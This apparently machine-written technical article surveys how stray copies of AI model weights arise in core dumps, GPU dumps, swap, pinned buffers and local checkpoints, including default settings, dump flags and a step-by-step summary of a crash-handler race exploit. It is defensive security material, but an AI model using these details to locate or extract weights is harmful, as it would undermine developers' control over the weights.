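# Incidental Copies of Model Weights in Crash Dumps, Local Disks and Uncleared Accelerator Memory

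## How weights move through a cluster and how stray copies arise

An incidental copy of model weights is a full or partial copy that a computer system makes as a by-product of running, debugging or restarting an AI job, outside the storage the developer set aside for the weights. Weights are the learned numbers that define a trained model. The largest models have a trillion or more of them, spread over many machines, and routine operations can leave copies behind. A crashing program may write its memory, including any weights it holds, to a file. An operating system that runs short of memory moves some of the data in memory to disk, which can include weights. A loading script may copy weight files to a local drive and never remove them.

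### Why a copy of the weights matters

A leading model is expensive to train but cheap to run. The research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect model weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). To use a model without restriction, someone who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, the structure of the network before training. RAND notes that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

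A lost copy also cannot be recalled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, makes this point about models that developers publish on purpose, and adds that the developer cannot force a fix onto other people's machines once they have downloaded the weights. Stolen weights would pose similar risks, and a thief could remove the model's safeguards without facing the legal and commercial pressures on a legitimate company. The report lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press coverage of Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, and someone passed them on.

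### From storage to chip and back

A model that is ready for use starts as a set of files in protected storage, such as a cloud storage service with access controls. The intended storage path is the approved route from protected storage to the memory of the accelerators (GPUs and similar chips that do the arithmetic) and back. Files in protected storage stay there until staff or a retention rule deletes them.

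To start a serving job, a server reads the weight files into host memory, the main memory of the machine that holds the accelerators. When the loading program exits, the operating system reclaims its memory. Linux normally overwrites a page of memory with zeros only just before giving it to another program. Until then, other ordinary programs can't read the old contents, but a tool that records the machine's whole memory can still capture them. Linux also keeps recently read file data in spare memory to speed up later reads, so weights can remain there after the loader has finished.

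From host memory the weights go to each GPU's main memory, which programmers call global memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes this transfer as happening once, when the service starts. The weights then stay there unchanged for as long as the service runs. They are unencrypted even under NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which encrypts traffic between host and GPU and controls which code may read GPU memory. According to *Memory hierarchy*, an online summary of NVIDIA's programming guide, data in global memory lasts as long as the application. This lifetime is how long the application may use the space, and the data is not necessarily overwritten when it ends. The GPU driver reclaims the space when the program exits, but whether the driver or the cloud operator clears it before the next user arrives has to be tested. Inside a running job, "freeing" memory usually just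 marks it as reusable.

In the last step, the weights move onto the chip. NVIDIA's *CUDA Refresher* describes a hierarchy in which each thread has its own registers, each compute unit has a small shared memory, and all the compute units use a common cache, with global memory behind these. GPU programs, called kernels, are short, often a single matrix multiplication, and they copy pieces of the weights into on-chip shared memory to avoid reading global memory repeatedly. The terminology is confusing because OpenCL, a cross-vendor programming framework, calls this on-chip space local memory, while NVIDIA's CUDA calls it shared memory and uses "local memory" for something else.

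On-chip shared memory is tiny. NVIDIA lists 160 compute units for the full version of its Blackwell Ultra GPU, and MLC's *Blackwell SM Architecture*, a diagram of the same chip family, shows 228 KB of shared memory in each. The total is about 36 MB, roughly one seven-thousandth of the GPU's main memory. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) explains that the programming model does not guarantee that on-chip contents will either persist or be erased between kernels. On some vendors' GPUs, a later program could read them. A programmer can overwrite the space with zeros before a kernel ends, but a compiler may remove those instructions because nothing later in the kernel uses the result.

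During training, weights also move from the GPUs back to storage, because they keep changing and a failure would otherwise lose them. At intervals the job saves a checkpoint, a deliberate record of the state of the run. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes the conventional sequence, in which the software allocates host memory, copies the state there from the GPUs, and then writes it to persistent storage while training continues. In tests on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) found that this method delayed training by 8.4 seconds per checkpoint instead of 28.6, but required an 18 GiB copy of the state in host memory for every checkpoint still being written.

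Some systems deliberately keep such copies after a crash. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate service on each machine that wrote checkpoints for the 501-billion-parameter model and could finish writing one even if the training job had died. Each new checkpoint overwrote the previous one in host-memory buffers, so the last would presumably stay there until the service released it. *BitSnap* (2025) describes keeping several checkpoints in host memory at once. In its example, one GPU's process fails to copy its data at iteration 100, and the states from iterations 80 and 60 are still available for the restart. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also places partial checkpoints in the memory of neighbouring machines. These copies are made intentionally but become incidental when the job ends for good and nobody releases the space.

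Weights can also move between machines without passing through storage. During Beam's reinforcement learning, the servers that ran the model fetched updated weights directly from the memory of the training machines and relayed them to one another. An inventory of checkpoint files would not list those copies.

### Sharding and a worked example

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so developers split them. A shard is the part that one accelerator or machine holds, and its size follows from simple arithmetic:

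**weight bytes per GPU = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ number of shards**

A model with one trillion parameters has 1 TB of weights when served at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter. Current hardware can hold that in one machine. NVIDIA lists 288 GB of memory for each of its Rubin GPUs and 2.3 TB for a board of eight; the older B300 and B200 boards have 2.1 TB and 1.4 TB. Split evenly across eight GPUs, the weights take up 125 GB on each. One version of the Rubin system also has 1.5 TB of host memory, so that server has room for one complete copy of the model in GPU memory and another in host memory.

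When the same model is trained at 16 bits, its weights take up 2 TB, but full sharding splits them across the GPUs. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) defines full sharding as each GPU keeping only its local piece of the parameters, gradients and optimizer state. With 1,024 GPUs, each holds about 2 GB of weights, and an eight-GPU server holds 16 GB, under one per cent of the model.

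Several things complicate the second figure. One is the rest of the training state, which includes gradients (the corrections computed at each step) and the optimizer's running averages. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, count 18 bytes per parameter in a common set-up:

- 2 bytes for the working weight
- 4 for the gradient
- 4 for a more precise master copy of the weight
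- 8 for two running averages

The trillion-parameter example then needs 18 TB, or about 18 GB per GPU. The master copy matters for security because it is a full set of weights, and *OOM* (2026) describes how each update to it produces the next working weights. It is therefore hard to infer what a stray file holds from its size. A 1 TB file could be a complete trillion-parameter model at 8 bits or about an eighteenth of the same model's training state. Beam's checkpoints take 7.7 TB in pretraining and 14.5 TB in reinforcement learning, for a model whose weights would take about 1 TB at 16 bits.

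The number of shards can also be much smaller than the number of GPUs. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid schemes in which each group of GPUs splits one complete set of weights among its members. If the 1,024 GPUs in the example worked in groups of 64, the cluster would contain 16 full copies of the model, with 31 GB on each GPU.

A fully sharded GPU also temporarily holds weights from other GPUs' shards. It needs whole weight matrices to do its calculations, so it gathers the missing pieces just before use and frees them just after, in both the forward and backward passes. Fan and colleagues note that existing software often gathers an entire Transformer block, one of the repeated layers of the model, at once. If the example model had 100 equal blocks, one block would take 20 GB, ten times the GPU's own share. Every block passes through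 the GPU's memory in turn, and freeing memory does not erase it, so remains of more than one block could be present at the same time. Other designs avoid much of this gathering. Tao and colleagues, who trained models of up to 1.2 trillion parameters on up to 512 GPUs, leave each GPU's part of the weights in place and send the data to the weights. How much of the model could be recovered from a single GPU therefore depends on the developer's choice of design as well as the number of GPUs.

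### Sorting incidental copies

Large jobs fail often, and each failure can lead to a memory dump, a debugging snapshot or a hurried restart from local files. Beam's pretraining run used 6,144 GPUs and had 103 recoveries in 21.9 days. Three questions help sort the copies that such events leave behind.

Copies of weights on a drive survive a power loss, while copies in memory are normally lost. Restarting a job does not have the same effect as cutting the power, because the machine usually stays on.

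The formula above gives a first estimate of how much of the model a stray copy holds, and gathering layers can raise that amount.

A stray copy may be readable by the next tenant (a user or organisation that shares the hardware, at the same time or in turn), an administrator, the cloud operator, or whoever ends up with a discarded drive. If the copy is encrypted, only someone with the key or access to a running system that has already unlocked the data can read it.

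| Incidental copy | Survives power loss? | How much of the model | Who might read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core dump (a file recording a program's memory, usually after a crash) | Yes, once on a drive | From one shard to the whole model | Anyone with access to the dump folder or to a system that collects dumps |
| Swap (disk space for memory pages that do not fit in main memory) | Yes | Scattered pieces of host memory | Administrators; a later holder of the drive |
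| Staged files (temporary copies on a machine's own drive) | Yes | Often complete files | Accounts on the machine; later tenants if nobody wipes the drive |
| Residue in host memory | No | Loaded files or checkpoint buffers | Administrators; tools that record all memory |
| Residue in GPU main memory | No | One GPU's shard, perhaps with gathered layers | The next tenant, if nothing clears the memory |
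| Residue in on-chip shared memory | No | Small fragments | The next program on the same GPU, on affected hardware |

Jain and colleagues observe that training tends to run on purpose-built clusters under close control, while serving is spread across rented machines in other companies' data centres. If that is right, the servers most likely to hold a complete model are also the ones its developer controls least.

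Several kinds of evidence exist on these copies. Software documentation establishes what a program writes by default and where, though an operator may have changed the settings. Laboratory experiments can prove that one user could read another's leftover data on a particular GPU and driver, but a later driver may behave differently. Forensic reconstructions test whether an investigator can turn raw memory back into a working model, and how much the investigator has to know beforehand. Tests of erasure methods compare what a wipe command should do with what remains on the device. Reports of real incidents come closest to practice, but they cover only the cases that somebody noticed and disclosed, which is a serious limit for copies that nobody knew existed. RAND's advice to centralize copies of weights has a similar limit, because an organisation can centralize only the copies it can find.

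## Core dumps and debugging snapshots from failed jobs

Core dumps help engineers work out why a program crashed, and a crashed AI job can leave more than one. Linux can record the program's host memory, and NVIDIA's driver can record the GPU's memory. If the operating system crashes, kdump can record the entire machine's host memory. Each type of dump has its own settings, so an operator who switches off one may still get the others.

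### Crashes on the CPU side

Linux writes a core dump when certain signals end a process, for example after the process tries to use memory that does not belong to it. Many AI jobs fail without such a signal. *CUDA Core Dump*, an August 2025 guide by Kaichao You for users of the vLLM serving software, explains that after a GPU error the driver normally marks the program's GPU session as unusable and leaves the program running. PyTorch then reports a Python error, and if the program simply exits, Linux writes no dump. Other failures do end in such a signal, for example when a bug crashes compiled code or when a process aborts itself after waiting too long for another process that has died.

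A core dump also leaves out some of the program's memory. According to *core(5)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual, Linux by default includes anonymous memory, which is not tied to any file, and omits memory that mirrors a file on disk. A loader that reads a weight file into a buffer creates anonymous memory, and a crash at that moment would put the weights in the dump. If the loader instead maps the file, Linux fetches pieces from the drive as the program needs them and leaves them out of the dump unless someone has changed the default filter settings. Checkpoint buffers in host memory are often anonymous and would then go into the dump, although a programmer can mark any region for exclusion.

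Weights that exist only on the GPU should not appear in a core dump. Linux never dumps pages that map to a hardware device, whatever the filter setting, and the manual gives a frame buffer as an example. It is reasonable to infer that this rule also covers weights in GPU main memory, since the CPU normally cannot read most of that memory directly. Memory that a program allocates for the CPU and GPU to share is an exception, because part of it may be in host memory when the crash happens. A serving process that crashes after it has finished loading and released its buffers would therefore leave few or no weights in a CPU dump, while one that crashes halfway through loading could leave many.

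By default, Linux names the file "core" and writes it to the process's working folder. On a cluster, that may be a shared network folder that many machines can read. Each process has a limit on the size of its core file, and a limit of zero prevents the file from being written. However, Linux does not enforce this limit when it pipes the dump to another program. Many distributions pipe dumps to systemd-coredump, the systemd service manager's dump handler, which has its own limits.

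The manual page for systemd's *coredump.conf* gives these defaults for a 64-bit machine:

- The handler compresses dumps and stores them in /var/lib/systemd/coredump/.
- It saves dumps of up to 32 GiB each.
- It deletes old dumps once the total passes 10% of the disk or 4 GiB, whichever is smaller, though a new dump can temporarily exceed this.

A 2 GB shard from the fully sharded training example would fit within these limits, but a 125 GB share of the served model would not. A machine with default settings is therefore unlikely to accumulate a large collection of dumps, although deleting a dump does not erase its data from the drive.

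Even with storage turned off, the handler has to write a dump to disk before it can extract a stack trace (the list of functions that were running). It then deletes the file. To prevent the write, an operator must also set the maximum size for processing to zero. When a program crashes in a container, which isolates it from other programs on the same machine, the handler saves the dump in the host machine's folder unless the operator has arranged for the container to receive its own dumps. A customer could therefore delete the container and leave behind a dump that only the host's administrator can see.

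Nor does a core dump require a crash. The debugger command gcore produces one from a running process.

### Crashes of the whole machine

If the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) crashes, no ordinary handler can run. With kdump, a second, small kernel takes over and makes the first kernel's memory available as a file. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an administrator can copy the whole file with an ordinary copy command or use a program called makedumpfile to save a filtered version.

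The filter decides whether weights get in. Red Hat's *Supported kdump filtering levels* lists five types of page that makedumpfile can leave out, each with a number:

| Number | Pages left out | Could they hold weights? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pages filled with zeros | No |
| 2 | Cache pages | Yes, from recently read weight files |
| 4 | Private cache pages | Possibly |
| 8 | User pages | Yes, in the loading and checkpoint buffers of running programs |
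| 16 | Free pages | Yes, as residue from programs that have ended |

An administrator combines exclusions by adding their numbers. Level 31 excludes all five page types, leaving only the kernel's own data. According to ManKier's *makedumpfile* page, the program tells the page types apart by examining how the crashed kernel was using memory, which requires the kernel's debugging information. A dump of a single process would not include the data left in free pages. The kernel crash image covers the machine's system memory, so weights held only on a GPU should again be absent.

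### NVIDIA's GPU core dumps

A GPU core dump is the most direct route from GPU main memory to a file. NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB* manual dates the feature to version 7.0 of CUDA, the company's GPU programming platform. It is off by default. A user can turn it on by setting the environment variable CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION to 1 before starting the program, or the program can turn it on itself.

When GPU core dumps are enabled, the driver saves the GPU's state after an error such as an illegal memory access. NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* describes the default dump as including every memory region the dump process can access. If the GPU is serving a model, this includes the weights on that GPU. During training, it also includes gradients, optimizer state and any layers the GPU has gathered from other shards.

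The user can then leave out parts of memory by setting flags:

| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| skip_global_memory | Leaves out GPU main memory, where the weights are |
| skip_shared_memory | Leaves out on-chip shared memory |
| skip_local_memory | Leaves out what CUDA calls local memory, the private data of each GPU thread |
| skip_constbank_memory | Leaves out constant memory, which holds items such as kernel parameters |
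| faulted_contexts_only | Leaves out GPU sessions that had no error |
| log_only | Logs the error without writing a dump file |

The dump file goes into the program's working folder by default. The debugger manual gives its name as "core_" followed by the time, host name, process number and ".nvcudmp". The API page gives "core.cuda." followed by the host name and process number. In an older account by the engineer zdevito, the name begins with "cudacoredump". Someone searching a cluster for GPU dumps would need to look for all three patterns and would still miss some, because users can choose their own file name or pipe the dump into another command.

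A GPU dump is usually accompanied by a CPU dump, because the driver by default aborts the host program after writing the GPU file, and the abort triggers the ordinary Linux core dump mechanism. The GPU flags don't affect what Linux then records from host memory. The skip_abort flag prevents the abort, but You advises against it after finding that it could let a program continue with corrupted data.

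### How often do full GPU dumps happen?

The vLLM guide suggests that full dumps of large models are uncommon. According to the guide, a program serving a large model fills almost all GPU memory, so a full dump would be an impractical hundreds of GiB. Its recommended command skips every type of GPU memory. The guide also advises against enabling GPU dumps in production, because the extra error checking slows the GPU, and suggests turning them on only once a developer can reliably reproduce the error. A program can appear frozen while the driver writes a full dump, which would take more than two minutes for a GPU with 288 GB of memory at 2 GB per second.

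Still, leaving out the weights takes an extra step. A developer who sets only the one variable needed to get a dump gets a full dump, including the weights. The instructions in zdevito's account set only that variable, with no flags. The account also recommends leaving dumps on for long periods, because rerunning the program under a debugger is impractical for a rare bug and the engineer wants the file ready when the fault next occurs. This is the opposite of You's advice, and rare bugs are most expensive in long training runs.

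Before the flags existed, users could set a separate variable to request a "lightweight" dump without GPU memory. NVIDIA removed support for that variable in CUDA 13.0, so an old launch script that still relies on it would presumably now produce a full dump.

The flags may not always work either. *Cuda core dump does not work properly when many device assert happens*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes a user who set all the memory flags but still saw the driver write about 60.7 GB of global memory. The user appears to have been running H100 GPUs with a 535-series driver. That series predates the flags, which may explain the result. A later vLLM guide, *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, shows a log from a test with the same flags in which the driver wrote 0 bytes of global memory. These are single cases, but an operator can check in minutes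 by crashing a small test program and reading the log.

NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer, which finds memory errors, can also generate GPU dumps. In another forum thread, *running compute-sanitizer with memcheck tool with command line*, a user reported that compute-sanitizer did not support the flags and that full dumps failed partway through for some memory sizes.

The best available control is probably to set the skip flags in the environment in which jobs start. Settings made there before CUDA initializes permanently override those a program makes for itself, so an operator can enforce the flags for every job, as long as users cannot change the environment. In confidential computing mode, NVIDIA supports GPU dumps only when the operator has enabled a special mode for developer tools.

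### Dumps of jobs that have not crashed

Large jobs often hang instead of crashing. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) treats hangs as a major category of failure. It distinguishes explicit failures, where error messages identify the cause, from implicit ones, such as jobs that stop making progress or produce invalid numbers.

NVIDIA lets users trigger a dump when a job hangs. If a user has set CUDA_ENABLE_USER_TRIGGERED_COREDUMP to 1, the driver opens a pipe, a file for passing data between programs, for each CUDA process that starts afterwards. Writing to the pipe triggers a dump. In You's demonstration, a test program enters an endless loop, one command writes a megabyte of zeros to its pipe, and the resulting file identifies the line of code where the GPU is stuck. The same flags control which memory is included, and the default is again to include everything. The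 pipe is also a security concern because anyone with permission to write to it can trigger a dump, though they would still need permission to read the resulting file.

Since CUDA 12.7, engineers can also create a GPU dump from the debugger without ending the program. This may matter more for a serving system than crash dumps do, because someone can copy the GPU's memory while customers keep using the model.

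### AMD's tools

AMD's software works similarly. OPALX's *amd lumi debug*, a guide for developers who use AMD GPUs, describes a GPU memory fault that leaves an ordinary Linux core file and another named "gpucore" followed by the process number. In the guide, developers enable these files by removing the limit on core file size and setting a debugging variable. They must merge the two files to use them in AMD's debugger.

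According to AMD, when that debugger writes a core file itself, it follows the Linux filter by default and skips regions that a program has marked for exclusion. These settings are not equivalent to NVIDIA's skip_global_memory flag. The amount of GPU memory in the "gpucore" file may depend on the software version, so an operator should assume that the file contains weights until a test shows otherwise.

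### Process and virtual-machine snapshots

Some tools save a running program so that it can resume later, perhaps on another machine. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) does this for Linux processes by writing their memory and other state to a set of files. It cannot read NVIDIA GPU memory by itself, so NVIDIA provides a tool called cuda-checkpoint, which pauses the program's GPU work, copies the contents of GPU memory into host memory and releases the GPU. CRIU then writes the host memory to disk, including the data copied from the GPU.

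The saved files must contain the weights for the program to resume, so they can't leave out GPU memory as a core dump can. Like checkpoints left in host memory, the files become incidental copies if nobody deletes them after the job moves elsewhere. Even before CRIU writes anything, the pause moves weights that existed only on the GPU into host memory, where swap and whole-machine dumps can capture them.

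A snapshot of a virtual machine can cover its drives, its memory or both. A drive snapshot keeps any core dumps and staged files on the drive, even after someone deletes the originals. A memory snapshot includes any weights in the virtual machine's system memory. A GPU assigned directly to the virtual machine has separate memory, which the virtualization software can save only if the GPU's driver supports it. Some virtual GPU products support saving it so that operators can suspend or move a virtual machine.

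### Saved tensors and memory profiles

Numerical faults require another kind of snapshot. A training run may suddenly produce invalid values, or a faulty chip may return wrong results without reporting an error. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 37 interruptions from such problems in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced them to seven host machines in investigations that took several hours to several days.

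Engineers can investigate a failure by saving tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up weights, gradients and intermediate results) and comparing them between machines or repeat runs. If the saved tensors include weights, the files are easier to use than a core dump, because they usually keep each array's shape and often the name of its layer. Core dump limits and GPU dump flags don't affect these files, because engineers create them deliberately as ordinary files. Published accounts rarely mention what happens to them afterwards.

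PyTorch's memory snapshots are much less of a concern because they don't contain the values stored in memory. Developers use them to find out why a job ran out of GPU memory. A snapshot records the address and size of each block of memory, when the program allocated or freed it, and which line of code was responsible. Someone who obtained one might infer the sizes of a model's layers and something about its architecture, but could not run the model.

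### How many dumps could a long run produce?

Published failure rates give a rough upper limit. The best-known figures are from Meta's Llama 3 in 2024, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the breakdown: hardware caused 78% of them, with GPU failures at 30.1% and GPU memory failures at 17.2%. More recently, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failure events in 55 days on a much smaller cluster of newer B200 GPUs. Dividing by the number of GPUs makes the rates comparable:

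| Run or cluster | GPUs | Reported failures | Per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Up to 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 0.47 |
| B200 cluster | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 0.61 |
| Beam pretraining | 6,144 | 103 recoveries in 21.9 days | 0.77 |
| Recurring job in the fault-tolerance study | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 0.29, assuming eight GPUs per server |

The definitions differ, so the ranking means little, but all four rates are within a factor of three of each other. Other published numbers are harder to use. *Mycroft* (2025) cites a failure every 45 minutes at Microsoft and at least one a day at ByteDance, without giving the number of GPUs beside either figure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* attributes 38,236 explicit failures in three months to a ByteDance system on 9,600 GPUs. That would be one every three and a half minutes, which is hard to reconcile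 with the 97% productive time reported for the same period, so the count probably covers many jobs.

At the rate in the fault-tolerance study, a 90-day run on 32,000 GPUs would have about 830 interruptions. Most would not trigger a GPU dump even with dumps enabled. Hardware caused 78% of interruptions in that study, and You explains that hardware errors, such as a failed connection between GPUs, do not trigger a dump because the driver can't attribute them to a particular GPU thread. Running out of GPU memory does not trigger one either. If all of the roughly 180 non-hardware interruptions produced full dumps of 80 GB each, the dumps would take up about 14 TB. The true number of dumps should be lower, since some of these failures have nothing to do with the GPU.

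A single failure can produce several dumps, however. You notes that when a program on one GPU exits, programs on other GPUs that were using its memory can hit illegal memory accesses. NVIDIA describes a similar effect for programs that share a GPU through its Multi-Process Service. If one triggers a dump, the others fail too, and each writes its own dump if it has core dumps enabled.

The theoretical maximum for the same run is more than 26 million CPU core files, assuming one process per GPU and a core file from every process at every interruption. Operators therefore have a reason to prevent these files apart from security, and larger clusters will strengthen it. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that, even if each network link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour.

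The number of dumps is also a poor guide to how much of a model they reveal. Shards from crashes on different days of a training run belong to different versions of the model. A served model's weights do not change, so eight dumps, one from each GPU in a server, could together hold every weight, even if the crashes were months apart. Someone who had all eight might still be unable to reassemble the model.

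### Who can read a dump

Linux normally lets users read the core dumps of their own processes but lets only the administrator read those of privileged programs. In *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (2025), the security company Qualys describes flaws it found that let users bypass this restriction in two widely used crash handlers. The handlers are Ubuntu's apport (CVE-2025-5054) and systemd-coredump (CVE-2025-4598), the default on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and Fedora.

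Both attacks exploit a short delay between the crash and the handler's check of who owned the program:

1. The attacker starts a privileged program and waits for it to load something secret.
2. The attacker makes it crash, and Linux begins to send its memory to the handler.
3. The attacker kills the crashed process and quickly starts an ordinary one with the same process number.
4. The handler examines the ordinary process by mistake and gives the attacker access to the privileged program's dump.

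Qualys used this to obtain password hashes (scrambled forms of users' passwords) on Ubuntu 24.04 and Fedora. The method would be of little use for stealing weights through apport, because the attacker has to kill the crashed program early and receives only what fits in a 64 KB buffer.

Another, more relevant flaw in systemd-coredump was that it did not check a marker Linux uses to show whether a process's memory is sensitive. Some background services start with administrator rights and then switch to an ordinary user's account. An attacker with access to that account could crash such a service and read its memory. Qualys recovered half of a server's private login key this way. A model server that switched accounts like this could be open to the same attack, but the attacker would need access to the account it switched to.

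Only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine can exploit these flaws. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, rated them medium severity (4.7 out of 10). *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available* (Galland, 2025) announced fixes the day after Qualys published its findings. For operators who could not update the handler immediately, Qualys recommended a setting that stops Linux from dumping privileged programs. That setting would not affect most AI jobs, which run as ordinary users.

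For those jobs, the normal permissions matter more than the flaws. If a team runs its training under one shared account, every member can read the dumps from every run without an attack. Dumps also tend to leave the machine that made them, because they are meant to help someone else find a bug. Kaichao You recommends saving GPU dumps to persistent storage, since a container's own files disappear when the job fails. If the memory flags are set, the saved file should contain no weights. If they aren't, following this advice turns a temporary copy of the weights into a lasting one. NVIDIA's debugger can open the file on a computer that has no GPU. Microsoft initially attributed the theft of a signing key in the Storm-0558 intrusion to a crash dump that had moved from a restricted network to a debugging environment.

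## Swap, staging on local drives and leftover files

Weights can also reach a machine's drives without a crash. Linux may move them there when memory runs short, and AI software often writes them there so that jobs load and recover faster. Both kinds of copy can be on the same drives as core dumps.

### Which memory Linux can swap out

Linux divides memory into pages, usually of 4 KB. When memory runs short, it looks for pages that programs have not used recently. If a page holds an unchanged copy of part of a file, Linux can drop the page and read the file again later. Anonymous pages have no such file, so Linux writes them to swap before it reuses the memory. As with core dumps, swap can therefore hold weights from ordinary buffers but not from mapped weight files. Linux reads a page back when the program next needs it, but the copy in swap can stay on the drive until something overwrites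 it.

Programs can exempt memory from swapping by locking it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Unevictable LRU Infrastructure* lists locked memory among the pages that Linux will not evict, along with files in certain memory-based file systems.

The buffers that feed a GPU are usually locked in RAM, so Linux can't swap them to disk. A GPU can copy data to and from host memory without the CPU's help, using each page's physical address. If Linux moved or swapped out a page during the transfer, the GPU would read or overwrite whatever had taken its place. According to NVIDIA's *Unified and System Memory* (2025), copies that run while the program does other work require page-locked memory, also called pinned memory. Memory allocated with the ordinary functions is not page-locked, and the operating system may swap it to disk. When a program copies from ordinary memory to the GPU, the driver first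 moves the data through a locked buffer of its own.

Locked, or pinned, memory can't reach swap, but programs tend to keep it for longer. ezyang (2026) explains in *Pinned memory*, a guide on PyTorch's website, that PyTorch, vLLM and the training software Megatron all keep it until the process exits. If a program deletes a 256 MiB pinned array, PyTorch still holds all 256 MiB until the program calls a separate function to release it. Weights in such a buffer could appear in a whole-machine dump long after the program has finished with them. Locking a lot of memory also leaves less for everything else, which makes Linux more likely to swap out unlocked pages.

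Weights are most likely to enter swap through offloading, in which developers who don't have enough GPU memory keep part of a model in host memory and copy it to the GPU when needed. Linux can swap those weights out, probably starting with the parts of the model that the job uses least, unless the software keeps them in pinned memory. Huawei's *Host Page-Locked Memory Usage* describes the same difference between ordinary and pinned memory for the company's accelerators.

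Like a core dump, swap normally doesn't contain weights that exist only in GPU main memory, unless the CPU and GPU share that memory. CUDA's unified memory provides this kind of sharing. It lets a program allocate more than the GPU can hold and moves pages between GPU and host memory, so weights that started on the GPU can end up on the host.

When a Linux machine hibernates, it saves an image of host memory to the swap device, switches off and restores the image at the next start. Page-locking gives no protection, because the image has to include locked pages too. The Linux kernel documentation gives a default limit on image size of around two-fifths of available memory, or about 800 GB on a machine with 2 TB. Servers in data centres rarely hibernate, so this matters mainly for workstations where researchers keep smaller models.

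### Swap in Kubernetes

Many AI clusters use Kubernetes, software that places and runs containers. By default, its agent on each machine, the kubelet, refuses to start on a Linux machine with swap enabled. Fewer clusters may keep that default in future, as Kubernetes (2025) reported in March 2025 that it was preparing its swap support for general release. It had also added protection against swapping out secrets, such as passwords and keys, but this protection does not cover weights in a program's ordinary memory.

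Kubernetes' *Swap memory management* gives the rules for version 1.36. Even when an administrator allows swap on a machine, pods can't use it unless the administrator also selects a mode called LimitedSwap. That mode excludes high-priority pods and those with a fixed memory allocation. Each eligible container gets a share of the swap space in proportion to its memory request:

**container's swap limit = memory request ÷ machine's total memory × swap available to pods**

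A container that requested 1 TB on a machine with 2 TB of memory and 200 GB of swap could swap out 100 GB, which is a tenth of a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter. The owner can prevent this by setting the container's memory request equal to its limit.

These rules leave two gaps. First, services that run outside Kubernetes' containers, such as a checkpoint service installed directly on the machine, can still swap under the default setting. Second, Kubernetes mounts its in-memory volumes with an option that prevents swapping, but Linux has officially supported that option only since version 6.3. If an older system lacks it, the kubelet logs a warning and continues without it. A checkpoint on such a volume could then be written to the drive even though its owner believes it exists only in memory.

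The Kubernetes project strongly recommends encrypting swap but leaves this to the administrator. Sidero Labs, whose operating system for Kubernetes clusters turns swap off by default, gives the same advice. Administrators often encrypt swap with a random key that is lost when the machine shuts down, so the old contents are unreadable after a restart. An administrator can still read swap while the machine is running.

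### Why AI systems keep weights close to the job

Swap can be avoided, but local checkpoints are harder to give up because they save a lot of time. Before Google introduced its tiered system, customers of its Kubernetes service could save a checkpoint to cloud storage only every 30 minutes and might wait another 30 minutes to read one back, according to Messer and Kakurin (2025) in *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing to optimize large AI training*. A large job that fails every few hours would lose much of its time this way. Messer and Kakurin estimate that a 6.5% gain in productive time would save almost $1 million on a week-long job using 1,000 machines at $88 an hour each.

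The usual solution is to save checkpoints in tiers. The job writes frequent checkpoints to its own machine's memory or drive, copies them to another machine in case the first one fails, and sends fewer of them to remote storage. SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs on different clouds, reports that using a local disk as a cache for cloud storage made checkpointing 9.6 times faster.

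Serving systems keep local copies for a similar reason. Fetching a 1 TB model over a network at 2 GB per second takes more than eight minutes, and a machine with the files on its own drives can skip that step after a restart. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, a guide to one of its training tools, recommends keeping the download cache for Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in a folder on the host machine. The cache then remains after a container is removed, and new containers can reuse it. These caches deserve more attention than most training leftovers because they usually hold complete models in files that standard software can load.

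Cloud services can also fill a local folder automatically. AWS's *Checkpoints in Amazon SageMaker AI* describes a feature that copies existing checkpoints from S3, Amazon's cloud storage, into the container when a job starts. A job that needs only the latest checkpoint could therefore start with several. If a job deletes a checkpoint in its container, the service also deletes the S3 copy.

### Three checkpoint systems

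Google Cloud's system saves each checkpoint to a RAM disk, a portion of host memory that programs use like a drive. A service called the Replicator runs on every machine, copying checkpoints to the RAM disks of one or more other machines and regularly backing them up to Cloud Storage. Messer and Kakurin report a 6.59% gain in productive time for a job on about 35,000 chips.

*Multi-tier checkpointing*, a guide for MaxText, which is training software that uses the system, gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 machines. At 12 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint takes 840 GB, or 26.25 GB per machine. The guide recommends a RAM disk of at least 60 GB on each machine, enough for two checkpoints and a margin. Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing* recommends room for 6.6 times the local checkpoint size on GPU machines that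 share copies with one other machine, compared with 2.2 times on machines with Google's own TPU chips.

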